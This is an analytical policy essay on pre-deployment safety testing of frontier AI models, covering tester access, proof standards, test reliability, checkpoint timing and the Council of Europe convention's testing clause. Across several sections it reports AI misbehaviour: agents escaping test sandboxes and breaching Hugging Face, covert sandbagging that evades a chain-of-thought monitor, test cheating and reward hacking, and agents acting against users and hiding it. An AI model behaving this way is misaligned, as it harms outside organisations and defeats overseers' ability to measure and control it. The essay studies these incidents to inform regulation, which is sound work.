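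Developers have reasons to limit testers' access, since an outsider with deep access could leak trade secrets or expose the weights to thieves. Belfield thinks that independent testers may need the weights themselves. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, has drawn up a matrix of the types of access and the risks each creates, for models whose weights the developer keeps private. AISI reduces the risk on its side by using code names for companies and tests and listing the staff who may see each one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that no one is required to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses AISI early access.

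The tests can also do harm. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a 2026 cyber evaluation in which the institute gave AI agents open internet access and turned off some of their safety filters. The agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A law that gives officials deep access to dangerous models should therefore set security standards for those officials.

### Testing Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K3

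In 2025 AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to see whether it would sabotage AI safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which placed Opus 4.5 in a simulated AI company as a research assistant. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played the human colleagues and made up the results of any commands Opus ran. It could also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. To make the setting realistic, the team copied the tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, by inspecting the requests it sends.

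The team varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the work would change Opus itself or a different model, and whether Opus worked alone or with a user. In some tasks, the purpose was to weaken a model's tendency to preserve itself. Every task gave Opus chances to deliberately do the work badly. Anthropic let the team read Opus's full chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The team also tested three other models for comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5, but could not read GPT-5's chain of thought.

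The testers found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but people read a sample of these and found only false alarms. Opus 4.5 often refused openly to help, particularly with research that would reduce a model's autonomy. Models can recognise tests, which makes good behaviour during them weaker evidence. Opus 4.5's output mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning.

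Souly and colleagues describe their results as initial evidence. A model might sabotage research only when it was confident that nobody would catch it, and the team did not test for other ways a model could cause harm. Officials could conclude that Opus 4.5 does not readily sabotage this kind of work, but not that it is safe. Even that limited conclusion is useful, because many companies will use the model for programming.

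The British and American institutes had a tighter deadline with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot made it available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. The institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.

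One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so real attacks would be harder. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes published these findings while Moonshot could still have kept the weights private, but neither could require it to.

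### Who has to prove what

Even with all this evidence, officials may be unable to tell whether a model is dangerous. Legislators therefore have to decide whether the authority must prove the model dangerous or the developer must prove it safe, and researchers disagree about which it should be.

Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues review, assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous. He thinks a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions very well and still be unable to help a non-expert make a weapon. Similarly, AISI says that a model with a perfect score on RepliBench, its test of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, might still fail to copy itself in reality.

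Righetti therefore wants researchers to decide what result would convince politicians and the public, then design a test that could produce it. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a biological weapon. Such a trial would give a government firm grounds for stopping a valuable product. But it would have to use harmless substitute tasks, and AISI found that studies with human participants take too long to cover every worrying ability. A developer could release several models while one trial was running.

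Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who also drafted the treaty with the 10²¹ FLOP threshold, want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies do in other high-risk industries. Ideally, a developer would have to show that it understands how its model reaches conclusions. Miotti and Wasil accept that no developer can do this today, and suggest that regulators might accept a broader assessment showing that risks stay below set levels. Insisting on the ideal standard would block every frontier model, so the strictness of the rule depends on what the regulator will accept instead.

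The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls on governments to set early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model may be close to crossing an agreed red line. The statement came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. Limited testing would be enough for models below the thresholds, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a high-confidence safety case, which the statement defines as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. Auditors with access to staff, systems and records would check the developer's claims, and states could forbid further training or release until independent experts had approved the case.

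The biology results for GPT-6 Astra would lead to different outcomes under each proposal. Righetti's standard would allow the release, because high scores on written questions do not prove that the model can help a novice in a laboratory. Miotti and Wasil's would delay it until OpenAI showed that the risk was acceptably low. Under the IDAIS proposal, the scores would require OpenAI to produce a safety case if governments used the company's thresholds.

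The IDAIS approach makes the best use of tests. If Righetti is right, cheap tests are good at clearing weak models, so they are a sensible way to decide which developers should have to prove more. But nobody yet knows how to produce a high-confidence quantitative safety case for a frontier model, and the scientists acknowledged in their statement that the necessary science did not exist. Until it does, officials will have to accept weaker arguments or stop every model above the threshold.

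### How far officials can rely on test results

AISI said in October 2024 that tests cannot certify a system as safe. One reason for caution is that a score depends on how the tester runs the test, including its wording and the amount of computation allowed. In 2026 AISI's *Blog* reported that raising the usual limits on computation changed both the measured ability of AI agents and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. OpenAI describes its results for Astra as a lower bound because better prompts, further training or longer runs might improve them.

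Scores can also be too high. AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability in 2026. In one OpenAI test, Astra failed to exploit the web browser flaw it was asked to exploit, then used a different flaw from its training data instead. Astra got full marks on the test overall, and OpenAI suspects that recall of such flaws inflated the score. The company then built a second version of the test using only flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

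Small samples add further uncertainty. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it twice in ten, according to Digital Today. A difference of one success could easily be due to chance. Ten failures in a row also don't prove that a model can't complete the attack, because a model that succeeds one time in five will fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). NIST has published guidance that encourages evaluators to state the statistical model behind their results, which would help officials see how much of a difference is due to chance.

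Tests also become too easy. By May 2026 the newest models were starting to exceed what AISI's cyber tests could measure, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A test that every new model passes cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one. A law that names particular tests would therefore need to be revised often, as a computation threshold does.

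Models may also be able to hide what they can do. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra underperforming covertly. The company has not reported that Astra does this without instructions. But Righetti's reasoning depends on a failed test being reassuring, and a failed test is less reassuring as models get better at failing on purpose.

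Testers cannot look for a danger that nobody has thought of. Miotti and Wasil argue that it is impossible to anticipate every way AI could cause harm, or every ability that might contribute to it. People can also find new uses for a model long after testing ends. On 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI released Astra, AISI published a new evaluation of how often models attack, without authorisation, software that other organisations depend on. In simulations, Astra did this more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A longer assessment before release might have caught this, but only if someone had thought to test for it.

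British officials have not become more confident since 2024. In September 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called testing "good but clearly insufficient" and urged countries to strengthen their defences (Stan 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). Testing methods are still improving. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with a task, which is the kind of evidence Righetti wants. For now, test results can justify delaying a release or demanding stronger safeguards, but an authority that approves a model based on them is still taking a risk.

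## When the check takes place

A frontier model exists for months before the public can use it. Its developer plans the training run, trains the model, tries out unfinished versions, uses the model internally and then releases it. A government can ask for evidence at any of these stages. Checking earlier can prevent more harm but gives officials less to test. If they wait for the finished model, it may already have done damage.

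| Checkpoint | What officials can know | What they can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | The planned computation, the security arrangements and a forecast of the model's abilities | The model's existence, and therefore its theft |
| During training | How unfinished versions score and whether they misbehave | Further training of a worrying model |
| Before internal use | The abilities of a nearly finished model, often without its safeguards | Harm from the developer's own use of it |
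| Before release | How the finished model and its safeguards perform | Misuse by the public |
| After a major change | How the new version differs, and how people have used the old one | Harm from the new version, if the developer still controls it |

### Before and during training

Belfield describes how checks before training could be introduced gradually. At first, a company would only have to notify the government that it planned a frontier training run. As models became more capable, it would also have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case for the run. This would cover the abilities and risks the company expected, its protection against theft and its plans for testing. Eventually, each run might need approval from regulators, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already do. Regulators would block a run if they were not satisfied that its risks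 were low enough.

Belfield thinks this would add little work, because companies already assess risks when they plan frontier training runs. A government could enforce the scheme by barring companies that ignored it from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips.

The weak point of a check before training is that it relies on predictions of what the model will be able to do. Belfield accepts that people often learn this only after training, or even after release. An official reading a risk assessment can check the security plans fairly well but can hardly check the predictions. Some draft treaties avoid the problem by banning the largest training runs. A regulator who decides on individual runs would have to base any refusal on a guess, so for now requiring notice and a security review seems easier to justify than requiring prior approval.

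Belfield also wants evaluations during the training run. Testers can compare each saved version of the model with the forecast, and the developer can pause training if the model's abilities far exceed it. These results are provisional, since later training can add both abilities and safeguards.

### The case for checking at release

Release is a clear legal event because a developer knows when it first gives outsiders access to a model, and the public soon knows too. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that release also produces information the company does not control, such as user reports, outside research and press coverage. An authority can therefore find out that a developer has skipped the check. The authority also has a finished system to test, with the safeguards that users will face.

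Many industries test products before release. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, gives the examples of crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices, where the main danger is to the product's users. METR agrees that testing AI models before release can prevent many harms, including criminals' use of a public model for hacking.

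A frontier model can harm people before its release. Thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist. Employees can misuse the model, and the model itself may pursue goals that its developer never intended, even during training. A test just before release comes too late to prevent these harms. METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

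### What happened before release in 2026

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of OpenAI's models' cyber abilities, and also broke into parts of the company's own research network. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the incident the most severe activity of this kind the company has found from its models.

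The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that, according to OpenAI (2026), was "never intended for public release", so a duty triggered by release would never have applied to it. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability, and Britain's AI Security Institute wants to test models the same way. The tests that give the best evidence are therefore among the riskiest things a developer does with a model. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that by September AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. Before such a test, an authority would learn more from checking the isolation and monitoring than from asking what the model can do, because the test is meant to find that out.

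One of OpenAI's teams noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, Constantin reports. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). The breach might not have happened if OpenAI had been required to report the first escape and an authority had had the power to halt the test. OpenAI later told EU regulators about the breach. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable under EU law but warns that future incidents may not be.

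OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Assessors who examined the training process might have spotted this, but a test of the finished model could show only the resulting behaviour. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the company promised stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's lifecycle and better-isolated test environments.

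Other developers have had similar trouble on a smaller scale. In May 2026 METR published a study of agents in internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and sometimes tried to hide what they had done.

The strongest models may also never go beyond internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicted that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first. In November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones. She wrote that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, and that people at both companies were debating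 whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

If a law required the check only before release, a company could avoid it by keeping its most powerful models internal. The company could still profit from them. Selling a product that ran on such a model would give outsiders access and trigger the duty, but selling a drug design or a piece of software that the model had produced would not. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the public has the proof but not the model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

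### Checking internal use

Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wants safeguards to cover risky internal uses of advanced models. Legislators who agree have to define when internal use begins. Kwon and Casper note that a model can gradually go from an experiment to a tool the company relies on, with no single deployment date. The stakes can be higher than with a public chatbot because internal versions often have fewer safeguards and may be able to change the company's code or launch training runs.

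According to Kwon and Casper, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with internal use separately from release. Large developers must send regulators a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every quarter. They must also review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Regulators receive no test data with the summaries and have no independent way to verify them. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a model's code and weights, but they would first have to know that the model existed. Its ban on deploying a model without complying would not cover use inside the company. It is an open question whether the EU AI Act covers internal use, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

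Quarterly reports can also miss a major change. A company might assess a model in January, then fine-tune it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February. By March the model could be much more capable, even if the company had judged each change too small to report. The EU's Code of Practice lists giving a model new tools or more computation when it runs as possible reasons to update its report, but there too the developer decides whether a change is material.

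annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a firmer rule. Developers would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each saved version of a model. They could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, although they could go on training it. The rule would cover models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. Filing the fingerprint would give internal use the clear starting date that it otherwise lacks. But the July breach happened during testing, which this proposal allows from the first day, so a waiting period would need rules on containment as well.

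Developers can produce useful evidence at this stage. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers disclose a model's capabilities, its uses, the safety measures around it and who oversees it. OpenAI replays past conversations using a new model to estimate how often the model will misbehave, and says this method can also inform risk assessments before internal use. A sensible law would keep the full assessment for release and require a shorter one before internal use, covering dangerous capabilities, the security of the weights and the monitoring of agents.

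### Why the check must come before open-weight release

The Centre for Future Generations warns that a danger may not come to light until after a model's release. A check after release can still do some good, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can add a safeguard or shut off access.

Neither step works once the weights are public, because the developer cannot withdraw copies that others have downloaded. An authority that discovers a danger the next day can only warn hospitals and banks to prepare. Any check meant to prevent harm therefore has to come before publication.

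The check should also be stricter for a model whose weights are released than for a hosted one. Testers need to measure what the model can do without its safeguards, since they have to assume someone will remove them. They also need to allow for improvement, because people will have years to find better prompts and tools for the same weights. A score just below a danger threshold is therefore less reassuring than it would be for a model the developer can withdraw.

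A staged release leaves time for the check. Moonshot AI, for example, offered Kimi K3 on its own servers before the planned publication of the weights. A law could require such an interval and treat publication of the weights as a separate event that needs its own evidence. The wait would also disadvantage defenders. OpenAI says Hugging Face's security team used open models to reconstruct the July attack.

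### What a fixed review period costs

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects published figures on how long outside testers have had before a release. Miclchen gathered the figures with an AI model's help and spot-checked them. Britain's institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, while METR first received a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025. Apollo Research, another outside tester, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks, and the voluntary American scheme has a window of 30 days.

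Suppose a law requires a review of 20 working days, or four weeks, and a typical model sells well for four months before a better one replaces it. If only one developer has to wait, it could lose almost a quarter of that selling time (28 days out of about 120). If all its rivals also have to wait, each model arrives four weeks late but sells for about as long as before. Users then lose the most, because their best available model is always four weeks older than it could have been. Testing a nearly final version, as AISI has considered, would shorten the delay.

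A fixed review period is easy to plan around, but it is the same length for harmless and dangerous models, and it ends on schedule even if the testers have not finished. A rule that the review lasts until the evidence is good enough avoids both problems but lets a slow authority hold up a product indefinitely. Either rule could also delay a new version that repairs a dangerous fault. To avoid such delays, annawang's proposal on internal use would let the auditor authorise early use of a particular version to deal with a specific emergency, and a rule on public release could include the same exception.

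Delaying public release may make people less safe. *Beware delaying public deployment* appeared in mid-2026, when Anthropic had been using its model Claude Mythos internally for four months without releasing it. The essay argues that during such a delay, the company can use the model to build a more capable successor, while most outside researchers and defenders cannot study the model or prepare for it. It also argues that power becomes more concentrated in the few companies with the best models. The essay advises against delaying public release unless the developer also slows its development and internal use of AI.

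The author concedes that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that early release helps rival developers speed up their own research. The argument is also stronger against a delay of many months than against a four-week review, which is a short time to wait to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A law could reduce the remaining problem by barring the developer from using the model to build its successor until the review ended. The developer would then lose four weeks of research help as well as four weeks of sales.

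## The testing clause in the Council of Europe's AI convention

The first binding treaty on AI includes a clause on testing AI systems before people start using them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 as its framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Countries outside Europe helped negotiate it and can join it.

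The testing clause is a single line in Article 16. It binds the *parties*, meaning the EU and the states that ratify the convention, but not the developers of AI systems. The clause may require a party to have a system tested, but it doesn't require the party to make anyone show the results to an authority or get approval before release.

### What Article 16 requires

Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems, considering their impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under its second paragraph, these measures must take account of a system's context and intended use, and of how severe and how likely the potential impacts are. They must apply repeatedly throughout the system's life and include monitoring and documentation. They must also "require, where appropriate, testing of artificial intelligence systems"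 before the systems are made available for first use and when they are significantly modified.

The clause does not specify who runs the tests. A party could give the job to the developer, the organisation that deploys the system or a public laboratory.

The convention also leaves open when "first use" begins. Its only article of definitions covers only the term "artificial intelligence system". One party could require tests before a developer uses a system internally, while another could reasonably decide that "making available" means supplying a system to someone else, and require no tests until release.

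The convention does not define "significantly modified" either, and it sets no numerical threshold like the EU's one-third of the original training computation. The explanatory report, the Council of Europe's commentary on the convention, lists eight kinds of activity in a system's life, from planning to retirement, and adds that they may start again after substantial changes in the system "or its intended use". A hospital that began using a general chatbot to decide which patients to see first might therefore need new tests, even if nobody had retrained the model.

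### How much the qualifiers leave to each government

Parties must "adopt or maintain" measures. According to the explanatory report, either new or existing rules may be enough. For example, a state whose medical device law already requires tests of diagnostic software can count that law towards its obligation. The measures need not be laws. The report also mentions administrative measures, guidance without legal force, court decisions and industry agreements that support self-regulation.

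The testing clause limits this flexibility, because measures adopted under it must "require" testing. A government circular that obliges every ministry to test its systems would qualify, but a voluntary code that companies can ignore would not, on the ordinary meaning of "require".

The measures must also be "graduated and differentiated". Each party must match them to the severity and probability of harm, so it can place heavy requirements on a police facial recognition system and none on a spam filter. The report leaves each party to balance the competing interests, and lets it consider the circumstances of private companies and its national agenda for AI. A government can therefore give some weight to attracting developers. But the report calls it crucial that each party begin by assessing the risks in a given context.

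"Where appropriate" qualifies the testing requirement itself, so each party decides which systems need tests. Its choice is limited because it must consider severity and probability, and because international law obliges states to carry out their treaties in good faith. A party would have trouble defending a decision to require no tests at all, but much less trouble if it required them only for systems that decide who receives welfare benefits.

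For a frontier model, these phrases affect the content of the tests more than whether tests happen. A government could hardly call it inappropriate to test a model like GPT-6 Astra, given OpenAI's own biology results. But it could comply by requiring only the tests OpenAI already runs, with thresholds OpenAI chooses.

### How the clause changed during drafting

The convention began as a stricter text with no testing clause. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft* (2022), which the chair of the negotiating committee proposed in June as a starting text, would have required parties to adopt a common method of risk assessment, with "clear, concrete and objective criteria" for identifying systems that posed significant risks. The method was to go in an appendix, which was still blank apart from the words "Under development". Developers and users of systems that met the criteria would have had to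 take all necessary preventive measures and keep records. Each party would also have needed independent supervisory authorities and a procedure for banning the design and development of a system as well as its use, so a government could have stopped a dangerous model before release.

The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (January 2023) removed the criteria and a list of banned practices that had included social scoring. Parties would instead have given developers and users "effective guidance", but would still have had to ensure that both took sufficient precautions. This draft also came closest to requiring an official check before use. A national authority would have had to assess the risks before anyone used an AI system to draft laws on the powers of the government, the courts and other democratic institutions. Few systems would have needed this check, and the next draft left it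 out.

The testing clause first appeared in July 2023, in the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention* (2023). Parties would have had to require measures against the risks already identified, including, "if appropriate, a requirement for prior testing". An asterisk marked the article as a proposal from the chair that the committee had not yet discussed. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published in December kept the wording but put the whole article in square brackets, which negotiators use for text they have not agreed on.

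The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention* (2024) shows that negotiators had strengthened the clause by March 2024. Testing became a separate item that no longer depended on someone first identifying a risk, and it now also covered significant modifications. The earlier wording had left each party to decide whether to require testing, but the new wording presupposed a requirement and left the party to decide where it applied. The March text still introduced the list with "should". The final version dropped that word, so the "shall" at the start of the sentence now governs every item, including testing.

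| Text | Testing before first use | Bans | National oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | Some practices banned outright, and a procedure for banning other systems | Independent authorities that supervise risk assessments |
| January 2023 | None | Power to ban certain applications | Independent authorities that supervise the handling of risks |
| July and December 2023 | "If appropriate", as one response to an identified risk | Mechanisms for banning certain uses | Independent bodies that oversee compliance with the convention |
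| May 2024 | "Where appropriate", and again after significant modification | A duty to assess whether certain uses need a ban | Independent bodies that oversee compliance with the convention |

Much of the text around the clause became weaker in the same months. The 2023 drafts would have made parties require, where appropriate, the publication of information about efforts to find and reduce risks, but the final text does not. Parties would also have had to consider the "severity, duration and reversibility" of harm. The final text replaced duration and reversibility with probability. A party could have used the word "reversibility" to justify stricter tests before a developer published a model's weights. The final text also omits a proposed article on protecting whistleblowers, which was still in brackets in December.

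The drafts do not record which governments wanted these changes. The December text lists competing options on the most disputed points without naming the states behind them. Civil society groups' objections are public, but they mostly concerned the convention's scope and the status of the rights in it.

### No threshold, no set tests and no duty to show results

The convention applies to AI systems of any size. A party may use a computation threshold to decide where testing is appropriate, but the convention doesn't suggest a figure or specify any tests. It covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which easily include racial bias in a recruitment system. It is less obvious that they include a model helping someone build a biological weapon, although a government could justify testing for that by the right to life. The preamble encourages parties to consider wider risks,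 including those to health and the environment, but doesn't require them to.

Several other articles deal with documents, authorities or reports, but none contains a duty to show test results before release.

Article 16 requires parties to have risks, impacts and the approach to managing them documented, but does not specify who should receive the documents. Article 14 requires measures to ensure that information about systems which could significantly affect human rights reaches "bodies authorised to access that information". But the article is about remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and it sets no deadline. A party could comply by letting an equality body request the records of a benefits system after a claimant complained. The information also has to be "relevant", which might or might not include test results.

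Article 26 requires each party to have one or more independent bodies with the powers, expertise and resources needed to oversee compliance with the convention. The July 2023 draft contained a similar requirement. Such a body could be a data protection authority, a human rights commission or an AI safety institute. It must check that the party's rules are working, but it does not have to examine each new model, and Article 26 gives it no power to block a release.

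Article 13 covers controlled environments, which governments often call regulatory sandboxes, where developers can experiment with and test AI systems under official supervision. This article was also softened during the negotiations. The drafts up to July 2023 obliged parties to provide such environments, while the final text only calls on them to enable these "as appropriate". Developers do not have to use one before releasing a system.

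A party can add all of these things in its own law. Article 22 lets any party give wider protection than the convention requires, so a state could require safety cases or official approval without breaching the convention.

### Companies, national security, defence and research

The developers of frontier models are private companies, which the convention treats differently from public bodies. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, a party only has to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can do this by applying Chapters II to VI to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". The testing clause is in Chapter V, so this choice determines whether the clause covers a company's release of a model to the public. A party must declare its choice when it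 signs or ratifies and can change it at any time.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists three declarations. Norway will apply the convention's chapters to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, which it does not specify.

Suppose a tax office uses a new model to select people for audits, and a software company uses the same model to run a public chatbot. In Norway, Article 16 would cover both uses once the convention bound the country. In Ukraine, it would cover the tax office's use, but the government could deal with the chatbot without any testing.

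The negotiators settled on this arrangement late. The 2022 draft covered both public and private actors. In December 2023 they were still considering that approach alongside two weaker ones, in which parties would take "appropriate steps" on private companies or deal with the risks "progressively". Like the weaker proposals, the final text treats public and private actors separately, but it lets a party choose full coverage.

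The convention also has exclusions that apply to both governments and companies. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, provided these comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. Three of the four versions under discussion in December 2023 limited this to "essential" security interests, but the final text omits that word. The exclusion depends on the activity, so the convention would still cover a developer's sale of a model to the public, even if an intelligence service also used the model. The voluntary American review of models' cyber abilities, which security agencies run, would probably be excluded. The convention excludes national defence unconditionally.

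The convention also excludes **research and development** on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception could matter for incidents like the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, which happened during a test and mainly involved a research prototype. A lawyer could argue that the exception covers a test able to reach outsiders' private data. But a party to the convention would then only have to address the risk, and no article requires a developer to tell an authority before such a test begins.

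### Reports and the Conference of the Parties

Once the convention is in force, its parties will meet as a Conference of the Parties. The conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text, hold public hearings, help settle disputes amicably, and consider additions or amendments to the convention. The convention sets no yearly schedule. The Council of Europe's Secretary General calls a meeting when necessary, and must do so if the organisation's Committee of Ministers or a majority of the parties requests one.

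Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The report covers what the party has done about both public bodies and private companies, in a format the conference will decide. The conference could ask parties to list the systems for which they require tests and to explain why they exempt the rest. This would put some pressure on a party that had read "where appropriate" very narrowly, because the other parties could compare its choices with their own. The articles on the conference and on reporting give the conference no power to inspect a party or penalise it.

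Parties must also exchange useful information, as appropriate, on AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The December 2023 draft of this duty included risks found in research, and the final text's research exclusion does not affect the duty. Governments could share test results on frontier models this way, though they are not obliged to obtain any.

### Do the qualifiers empty the duty?

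Civil society groups argued throughout the negotiations that the text was becoming too weak. In July, the Swiss digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft (2023) published a joint statement objecting to the convention restating established rights "as mere principles". The same month, ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) reported a call for a broad scope and no blanket exemptions for defence or national security. ECNL, a centre for non-profit law, represented international non-governmental organisations in the committee. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Shares Draft for International AI Treaty*, experts and campaigners asked the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly in 2024 to extend the finished draft to private companies and to systems that governments label "national security".

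These objections were to the whole convention, but they also apply to the testing clause. A government that wanted to do as little as possible could choose "other appropriate measures" for companies and point to its existing consumer law. It could require tests only for a few systems that its own ministries use to make decisions about people, and exclude its security services. Two years after joining, it would report these measures to the conference. A frontier developer in that country could release a model without any legal duty to test it, and the other parties would struggle to show a breach.

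Defenders of the convention can reply that a framework convention is meant to set a minimum that many states can accept, and that parties can add detail later. The preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, and one of them could be a protocol on frontier models with a threshold, specified tests and a duty to report the results. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had earlier called for a binding instrument that covered everyone involved and included mechanisms to ensure its implementation, and it warmly welcomed the finished draft.

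A protocol is a realistic route because it binds only the states that join it. An amendment would be harder to bring into force. Under the procedure in the December 2023 draft, which the final text kept, every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect, so a single state could hold it up indefinitely. But protocols can also take a long time, while leading AI developers replace their models every few months. The Council of Europe's data protection convention dates from 1981, and a protocol requiring independent supervisory authorities opened for signature only in 2001.

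The critics are therefore right about frontier models, at least until a protocol exists. The clause will probably have more effect on AI in government, because parties must apply the convention there. A citizen or member of parliament could cite the clause if a ministry wanted to introduce an untested system, and the ministry would have to explain why testing was not appropriate. This would be a significant change in a country with no AI law of its own.

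### Signatures and ratifications

The convention is not yet in force, so it binds nobody. It has 21 signatories, 15 of which are member states of the Council of Europe. China has not signed. Ten signatories, including the United States, Britain and the EU, signed on 5 September 2024, the day the convention opened for signature. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and others followed, and Albania became the latest on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

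Only two signatories have ratified the convention. The EU did so on 15 May 2026, at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe treaty office's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The office's list for November shows no further change to the convention.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so it counts only towards the five. Three more signatories have to ratify, including at least two member states. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If all three ratified in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027, and the first national reports would be due by the spring of 2029.

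Even then, it would not bind the countries where most frontier models come from. The United States has signed but not ratified the convention, so it does not cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. These companies would still have to follow any testing rules that a party applied to models on its own market.

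## What governments have promised in declarations

Governments have also made promises about testing in declarations, which are not legally binding. A declaration needs no ratification, so leaders can agree on one in weeks, and companies can sign it alongside them. Three texts from 2023 and 2024 encouraged or committed developers to assess their models before release but left most of the details to them. In September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries called for "mandatory pre-deployment testing". Seven weeks later, governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris that doesn't require a test before release.

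| Text | Who must act | Testing before release | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code (October 2023) | Developers | The developer's own tests and independent ones | The public, in a report on each significant new model |
| Bletchley testing plan (November 2023) | Governments and developers | Governments take part in tests before and after release | The governments that take part |
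| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Developers | A risk assessment before release | The public in outline, and home governments in more detail "as appropriate" |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | Mainly companies | "Mandatory" testing and independent evaluation | Independent evaluators get access, but the text names no recipient for the results |
| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | Governments and developers | Only if national standards require it | The public, for findings that are not sensitive |

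### The promises of 2023 and 2024

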